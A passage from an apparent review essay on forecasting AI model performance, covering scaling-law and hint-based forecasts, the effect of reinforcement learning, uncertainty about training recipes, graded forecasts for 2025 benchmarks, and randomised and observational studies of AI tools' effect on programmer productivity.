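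Some ways of making a test easier add no information about the models. If testers give the correct answer 30% of the time, any two models that would otherwise score zero will both score 30%, however different their underlying abilities are. A hint is useful only if a better model can do more with it. Delphi's small models, below $10^{22}$ FLOP, scored at most 12% even when the prompt included the entire worked solution except the final answer.

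#### Luck in training and testing

The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on the number of training runs at each size. Runs of one recipe that differ only in their random seed produce slightly different models. The original Delphi ladder had only one seed at most sizes, so van Adrichem and colleagues trained more. Over nine choices of which small models to include, the forecasts from logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points with several seeds at each size, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seed.

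There is only one finished model at $10^{23}$ FLOP, so nobody knows how much of its 25.9% score is due to luck. The score also depends on which 256 problems were sampled, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, close to the error of the best forecast. Some of this luck may cancel out because the small models were tested on the same problems, but an error of 3 points on one benchmark is not strong evidence that the method is accurate to 3 points in general.

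#### What a real forecast would need

All of these results are reconstructions, made after the target models had finished training. The researchers also chose their formula after seeing how accuracy changed across whole families, including the largest models, so the results are weaker evidence than forecasts registered in advance. Delphi is the only one of the five families designed as a series of sizes with a single training recipe. Models within the released families may differ in more than size.

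Two of the hint methods also need a correct worked solution to every problem, and the third needs a stronger model that divides text into the same tokens. The teacher for Delphi was an 8-billion-parameter model that was given the solution, so a developer at the frontier wouldn't necessarily need a model better than its own. But the forecasts were poor when the researchers took teachers from within the released families. Tasks that no person or model has solved yet have no solution to put in a hint, and these may be the tasks on which developers and governments most want to predict performance.

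### After reinforcement learning

Nearly all the forecasts of untrained models so far stop at the end of the main training run. The exceptions are those for the released families, whose scores already include the effects of post-training. But reinforcement learning after the main run can change the results a great deal. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* trained the largest Delphi model further on hard competition mathematics, and the share of attempts that earned a reward rose from about 4% to about 29% in 160 steps. The model's size and original training compute did not change, so a law based on them would have given the same forecast for both scores.

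The 29% was measured on the training problems, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Some of it may also come from the model learning to present its answers in the required form. Even so, the run shows that a result can depend heavily on a detail such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's attempts are. The usual recipe sets it to 1.0, but on this model the training signal collapsed above about 0.5, which the developer discovered by trying several values. Someone forecasting the result from the standard recipe would probably have wrongly expected success.

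A developer could predict the gains from reinforcement learning in two ways. They could follow one model for the first hundred steps and predict its score after a thousand, or they could train several small models the same way and predict how much a larger one would gain. The second seems riskier, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its successes. The Delphi recipe has the model attempt each problem eight times and rewards the better attempts. A model that succeeds 4% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a chance of under 1%. Small models might therefore show no benefit from reinforcement learning, even if a larger model would improve quickly.

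Hints might also make reinforcement learning more predictable. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention this as a possible use of their method, though they haven't tested it. They also cite research that ranks untuned models by having them continue from partway through a successful attempt at a programming task. Ranking models is easier than predicting their scores, but it might be enough for a developer who only needs to choose which one to train further.

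Forecasts of what a given amount of compute can achieve may go out of date as post-training improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates, for each amount of training compute, the accuracy that only about 2% of models should exceed. On four benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), these limits stayed stable over time. On hard mathematics and instruction following, later models exceeded the limits estimated from earlier ones. Developers can train both skills with automatically checked answers, so better post-training is a plausible cause, but better training text could have had the same effect. To separate the two, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning recipe to a series of models of increasing size and publish a forecast for the largest before training it.

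## Forecasting next-generation models whose design is unknown

Nearly all forecasts of untrained models so far have started from a known recipe. For example, Marin had already chosen the architecture, the data and the rule for the learning rate when it predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model. People who ask how good the next model from OpenAI or Google will be usually know none of these things, and the company may not have decided them yet. They need an *unconditional forecast*, a prediction of the next model's score that does not assume a particular recipe.

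Even a perfect scaling law would not have been enough to forecast GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, because the forecaster would also have had to predict how OpenAI would train it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing that trend would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP for the main training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

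The scaling law itself may have been accurate. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, fits benchmark scores to compute for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and estimates how much a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should improve on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 improved by at least that much. This check is weak evidence because it came after the result and used another company's models. But if it's right, the conditional forecast held and OpenAI changed its recipe anyway. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

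It can be unclear what counts as "the next model". The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) suggests that OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by further training the same base model in different ways, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If so, a forecaster who expected each new name to mean a newly trained base model would have been wrong about what they were forecasting.

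### How much the missing recipe costs

The formula that split a forecaster's uncertainty into two parts earlier is called the law of total variance. Suppose a scaling law predicts the score of any given recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the expected scores of the plausible recipes have a standard deviation of 12 points. The overall standard deviation is then

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 12^2} \approx 12.4.$$

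A perfect scaling law would reduce this only to 12, but information that halved the spread between recipes would reduce it to 6.7. So an outsider might learn more from a reliable rumour about the developer's plans than from years of work on scaling laws.

The average can also misrepresent what the forecaster believes. Suppose the developer is equally likely to train a much larger model, with an expected score of 58, or to spend the money on reinforcement learning, with an expected score of 82. The spread between recipes is again 12 points and the average forecast is 70. If the errors for each recipe follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the chance that the model scores within 5 points of 70 is only about 1%. Publishing both forecasts with their probabilities would be more useful. Once the developer revealed the recipe, readers could also see whether the forecaster had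 misjudged which recipe the developer would choose or how well it would score.

Forecasters can only average over recipes they have thought of. Suppose a forecaster leaves out a recipe that has a 20% chance of being used and would score 30 points more than the rest. The forecast will be 6 points too low on average. The forecaster will also report a standard deviation of 3 points when it should be 12.4, because the omitted recipe alone adds a spread of $30\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 12$ points.

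Something like this happened with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The best score took all of the next year to rise another 17 points. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, had registered her predictions for 2025 about a week before the announcement. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath.

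Real families of models differ in the way the formula supposes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and combined them into one measure of general capability, a weighted average that explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, this measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The families had very different lines, though. These are the values that four of the fitted lines give:

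| Family | Gain from ten times the compute | At $10^{23}$ FLOP | At $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| CodeLlama | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.45 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

The lines for CodeLlama and OPT are almost level at $10^{23}$ FLOP but 0.47 apart at $10^{24}$. OPT would need about 17,000 times as much compute to reach the value that Qwen has at $10^{23}$. That number is only illustrative, because it extends OPT's line far beyond any OPT model, but it shows how little we can infer from compute alone about a model from an unknown family. The straight lines also make the fit look a little better than it is, because many of the families contain only a few models.

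Ruan and colleagues work around these differences by measuring a model's general capability on simple benchmarks and using it to predict the model's performance on harder tasks. The method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent well. But it requires test results from the model itself, or at least from others in its family, so it can't make up for not knowing the training recipe of a family that doesn't exist yet.

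### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt forecasts of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history either. The second premise is the important one, and it is appealing because anyone who could say today exactly what researchers will discover next year would already have made the discovery.

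In AI, the argument applies to the recipes for training models. If someone in 2021 could have described the training of reasoning models in enough detail to calculate their scores, they would already have known how to build one, given enough computing power. So no forecaster can list every recipe for a model several years away, however much they know about the field.

Popper's argument covers only part of what a forecaster doesn't know. Much of the next model's design may consist of familiar methods and more chips, and the developer may have settled it months ago. Outsiders don't know those parts because the developer keeps them secret, and a leak would reveal them. Popper also said that his argument did not rule out predicting that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and a scaling law is such a prediction.

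A more ambitious reply is that forecasters don't need to know what researchers will discover if they can predict the average effect of the discoveries. Insurers don't know which houses will burn down next year, but they can estimate how many will. Similarly, researchers may find hundreds of small improvements a year whose total effect hardly changes from year to year, even though no single improvement is predictable.

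How well a past trend predicts next year's progress depends on the size of the discoveries behind it. On a capability index with no upper limit, if 100 independent improvements a year each add 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the yearly gain averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 1. If all progress instead comes from rare breakthroughs, each worth 100 points, with a 10% chance of one in any year, the average yearly gain is still 10 points, but the standard deviation is 30. The trend over a century might look similar in both cases, but a forecast for next year would be good in the first and nearly useless in the second.

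### Does the average effect follow a trend?

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* offers a test of the reply because it covers thousands of models with different and often unknown post-training. The researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, fitted curves for the accuracy limits mentioned earlier to the models from one period, and checked those curves against the models from the next.

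The *coverage error* is the share of later models at or below the curve minus the intended 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on the four benchmarks (out of six) whose limits were stable. The largest errors were on the hardest section of MATH, a set of competition problems.

If 96% of later models fall below the curve instead of the intended 98%, the error is only 2 points, but twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. In the other direction, the error can't be larger than 2 points, because at most 100% of models can fall below a curve, so a useless curve that predicted 100% accuracy for every model would pass. The researchers therefore also used a *pinball loss*, which penalises a curve heavily for each point by which a model beats it and lightly for each point by which a model falls short. On the later models, the curves' pinball loss was about 21% lower than that of a single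 number that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore improved the forecasts, but forecasts that ignored it weren't terrible.

These tests were also fairly easy. After the first period, which ended in June 2024, each period lasted three months, so the curves only had to hold for one more quarter. Many of the later models weren't really new, since in all four periods more than a hundred of them were variants of a single base model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. The researchers also left out later models whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier ones. Their main tests therefore show how well the curves hold over time but provide little evidence about whether they extend to larger models, which a forecast about the next frontier model also requires.

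A harder test used about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, including new families. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most tasks. Hard mathematics was again the main exception, and nearly all the change there came at the high end of compute.

In a separate analysis by model size, the researchers estimated how the 98% limit changed over the period for models with 13 billion parameters. It rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, although the curve based on compute was stable for that benchmark. A forecaster who knew only the next model's size would therefore have been badly wrong on both. The limits probably rose because developers now train models of a given size on far more text.

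So the reply to Popper seems to hold for some abilities over short periods, but to fail for the ability that reinforcement learning changed most. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that a new kind of recipe could raise the limit at the same compute, and that later models would then beat the curve. Forecasters would know to refit the curve only after those models had arrived.

### The best model and one company's next model

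Not knowing the recipe matters less when forecasting the best model anyone will have built by a certain date. Developers try many recipes and drop the bad ones, and the forecaster doesn't have to know which one wins. Suppose ten recipes have expected scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 points. If developers always find the best of the ten, its expected score will be about 18 points above the average, with a standard deviation of only about 7.

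Competition may narrow the range further. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described the leading company as three to nine months ahead of its rivals. When the project graded the scenario in early 2026, it estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. If companies with different recipes reach similar levels of capability at similar times, knowing one company's recipe adds little to a forecast of the overall frontier.

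Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) produced some direct evidence on this point by comparing forecasts from training compute with forecasts from nothing but a release date. They considered only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten. Some of their methods went straight from compute or date to the benchmark score. Others went through an intermediate measure, either a common factor like the one in Ruan and colleagues' work or an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The researchers fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

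| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date did about as well as compute in the direct method and better in the other two. This counts against the premise that missing specifications make forecasts worse, at least for the frontier, because a date contains no information about a model's recipe. It probably works because it tracks everything that improves with time, including algorithms. But compute is only one part of a recipe, and the compute figures excluded post-training. The tests also covered few frontier models, and some spanned only two months.

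How a model is built still matters when forecasting one company's next model. A forecaster in early 2025 could have correctly predicted the best coding score at the end of the year but been wrong about which company would have it, how large the model would be and what it would cost to run.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the method with dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for a simple harness of their own and for the best harnesses that anyone had published. Around the same time, 421 people took part in a survey by AI Digest, which asked them to predict several benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the outcomes. In the table, the starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open:

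| Benchmark | Start | Pimpale, simple harness | Pimpale, best harness | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | none | none | 60% | 72.6% |
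| FrontierMath | 24% | none | none | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench isn't a percentage. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as a human expert.

The survey's medians look good, especially for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. A fairer test is to compare them with a forecast of no change. Their error was over 90% smaller than that forecast's on those two benchmarks, 74% smaller on OSWorld and 57% smaller on Cybench, but only 23% smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the score moved by just 9 points. Roughly two thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered after o3's announcement, which gave them a better starting point than those who answered earlier.

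Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, which is within the typical error of their earlier tests. Their 54% forecast was for a basic harness that allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens, so it can't be judged by the actual score of 80.9%, which was reached with better harnesses. Scoring it would require running the same harness on the best model of January 2026. The harness also made a large difference at the time of the forecast. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the basic harness and 62% with the best public one.

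They also estimated when models would match the human expert on RE-Bench, with a best guess of December 2026 and a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models matched the expert by the end of 2025. That is inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

#### A flawed yardstick

Several forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project found that the best score by then was 74.5%. Epoch AI was puzzled by the slow progress. It doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

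An audit OpenAI published in February 2026, described on Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), makes faulty problems a more likely explanation. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and forecasts of 87% and 88% could not have come true.

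In practice, faulty tests don't set a strict limit on scores, because they may still accept some solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. Faulty tests may therefore have lowered the 80.9% outcome while this exposure raised it, so nobody can say how much of the forecasters' 6- or 7-point miss was their own fault.

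### Revenue, risk and public concern

Forecasters in the survey did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion in December 2025 (that month's revenue times twelve). The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion.

Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure, not from the difficulty of predicting future AI. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the current total, but its number for OpenAI was from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for just under half of the error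 and the underestimated growth rate for the rest.

Epoch AI read the forecasters' written reasons and found that many had assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which gives at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. On either reading, much of the error was about the companies' revenue at the time. The companies also earned some of the year's revenue from models that already existed when the survey opened, so the question was only partly about hypothetical systems. *AI 2027*, which forecast a single company's revenue over a shorter period, came closer. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

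Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

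Forecasters overestimated public concern, however. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Do forecasters lean in one direction?

Older forecasts of AI progress tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who made predictions between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Some were subject experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. On the 38 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*,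 both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Language models did much better than either group had expected on MATH, on the general knowledge test MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is again substantially underestimating progress.

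Raising every forecast would not reliably correct for this, because *AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction and predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure is an average over categories, while a simple average over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project was grading its own work, but it preferred the lowest of the three figures.

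The difference probably has a lot to do with who was forecasting. Half of the people in AI Digest's survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did about as well as those who expected it later, so beliefs about the distant future seem to have been a poor guide to forecasting skill over one year.

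### Whether the forecasts share a measure

All these comparisons assume that the forecast score and the outcome score measure the same thing, but often they differ slightly. The RE-Bench outcome came from only five of its seven tasks, and the Cybench result left out one of forty. When Epoch AI first published its comparison, the recorded outcome for OSWorld was 66.3%. It later rose to 72.6%, which doubled the apparent error of the median forecast from 6.3 points to 12.6.

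*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data but became an audit of that data. The audit covers 62 models up to August 2026. Training compute is available for 43 of them, and 26 have a *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Only seven models have both figures. Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 open models has a time horizon.

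This makes the premise about missing specifications hard to test. Researchers must eventually learn a model's compute to find out whether knowing it earlier would have improved a forecast, and for the strongest models they often never do. The seven complete cases are mostly older models, and companies that publish their compute may differ from those that don't.

Tests also change. Seven models had results on both METR's first set of tasks and the set that replaced it. Costa found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If time horizons had doubled every seven months on the old tasks, they would double about every 5.8 months on the new tasks for the same models. The new version may well be better, but a forecaster who joined old results to new ones could mistake the effect of the new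 tasks for a change in AI capabilities.

Whether differences between models grow on a harder test can depend on the scale. Six models in the audit had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The differences between them were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points, but about the same size on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The two tests also differ in content, so neither result is simply correct.

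Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, whose time horizons make up 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. If METR's tasks happened to favour the skills that developers train most, all 52 results would share that bias, so agreement among them would not be evidence against it.

The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the models for a particular analysis, so the audit's percentages don't describe all AI models. Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible and proposes remedies, including testing the same models on the old and new versions of a benchmark. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between two versions would take about 23 to 31 such models, several times as many as either comparison had. Researchers would also have to test them before the old version becomes too easy to show differences between the models.

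## Predicting what existing AI tools do to productivity

Zhou and colleagues chose GPT-4's effect on programmers' productivity as the easier prediction in their comparison. But when researchers asked experts in 2025 to predict the effect of newer tools that also already existed, the experts got the direction wrong.

### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards.

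Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours per task.

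METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. These were the average estimates of how AI would change the time needed:

| Source | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| Economists | −39% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 19 percentage points, while the developers' forecast missed by 43 and the experts' by almost 60. METR had told the experts about the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and had offered most of the experts up to $50 for an accurate forecast.

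The developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged the difference AI makes, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both ways. A developer who finishes a task with AI in 70 minutes never finds out whether it would have taken 60 or 90 without it. This may be why they still believed after the study that AI had sped them up by 20%.

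Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI tools were unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. The trial was too small to test each cause separately, so this list is only suggestive.

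### An earlier trial with the opposite result

In 2022, AI appeared to make programmers much faster. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the programmer typed. They hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them Copilot. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

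Afterwards, both groups estimated that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, which was too low. If they meant 35% more output per hour, the tool would save only 26% of the time. People underestimated an AI tool's effect in 2022 and overestimated it in 2025, so forecasters could not have corrected the second estimate by learning from the first.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the trials. The web server was a small, self-contained program, and Becker and colleagues point out that the model's training data probably included a lot of similar code. METR's developers were changing large programs, and the AI had much less information about those programs than they did. The 2025 tools were far more capable than the 2022 Copilot, but their measured effect was worse, so a tool's capability is not enough to predict its effect on productivity.

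Studies disagree about whether AI tools help experienced or inexperienced programmers more. Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained more. According to the Complexity Science Hub, an Austrian research institute, a 2026 study in *Science* found that senior developers became more productive, while those early in their careers gained no significant benefit. That study estimated that AI had raised overall code contributions by only 3.6%. "Experience" can mean years of programming or knowledge of a particular project, and METR's developers had an unusual amount of both.

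### Why the follow-up was harder

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

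METR considers these figures unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

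Leaving out a few tasks like that can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a reduction of 52%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the measured reduction is 10%.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but it has only weak evidence about how much larger. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026),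 used values deliberately chosen to favour a high speedup and estimated about 20%.

In this trial, METR studied existing tools with a tested method and a larger sample than before, but it learned less about their effect. Measuring that effect will probably get harder as the tools improve, because people will be less willing to give up more useful tools for a study.

### Counting pull requests

Researchers can avoid this problem by observing people who use AI in their normal work, but then they have no randomly chosen group working without AI for comparison. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged.

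*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

Not all of that increase came from AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers modeled it as a one-time increase, their estimates ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical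 method.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first result, since the developers in that study also worked on old projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which counts against the explanation that people split their work into smaller ones because they knew their employer counted pull requests. The number of bug fixes grew faster than the number of new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI.

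The count also doesn't reflect a change in how the company checked its code. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't collapse, but some defects may take longer to appear.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI at several stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

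| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The paper's headline figure of about 180% more commits comes from adding the effects of autocomplete, these agents and others that work without supervision. The corresponding figure for releases is 30%. It excludes the unsupervised agents, which can't publish releases themselves, but the increase in commits would still be about 140% without them.

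These percentages are averages of individual gains, and less active developers gained more. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The release figure for agents also combines 29% for Anthropic's Claude Code with close to zero for the other two products.

Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller gains at later stages with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If human work stays the same and the previous stage's output is multiplied by $X$, a simple version of the model multiplies the next stage's output by

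$$Y = \left(0.75X^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent comes from an estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human work. Even with unlimited code, $Y$ can't exceed about 1.59, because people still have to do the rest. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, from lines to releases, predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. That agreement is not strong evidence for the model, because its constants were chosen to fit the autocomplete results.

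The agents provide a better test of the formula. Given their measured effect on lines of code, it predicts 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the real increases were 109% and 20%. The predictions were too low because agents also help with later stages, which autocomplete didn't. Someone who had studied autocomplete thoroughly would therefore have greatly underestimated how much agents increase commits and releases, even if they had known exactly how much code agents would produce.

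App releases can rise without an increase in use. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

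The prediction "AI will double programmers' productivity" can be true if productivity is measured in commits but false if it is measured in releases. The choice of measure also mattered in METR's first trial. Developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, so counting lines would have shown a gain even though the tasks took longer.

Measuring time can also mislead, because AI changes which tasks people choose. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work. Suppose AI cuts a task from ten hours to one, but the result is worth only two hours of the developer's usual work, so the developer would not have done it without AI. The developer is ten times as fast at that task but only twice as productive during that hour.

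### What people can learn from a trial

METR's first trial shows that forecasts about existing tools can be very wrong, but also that researchers can correct them quickly by testing the tools, which they can't do with models that don't exist. The trial began in February 2025, and METR published the result in July.

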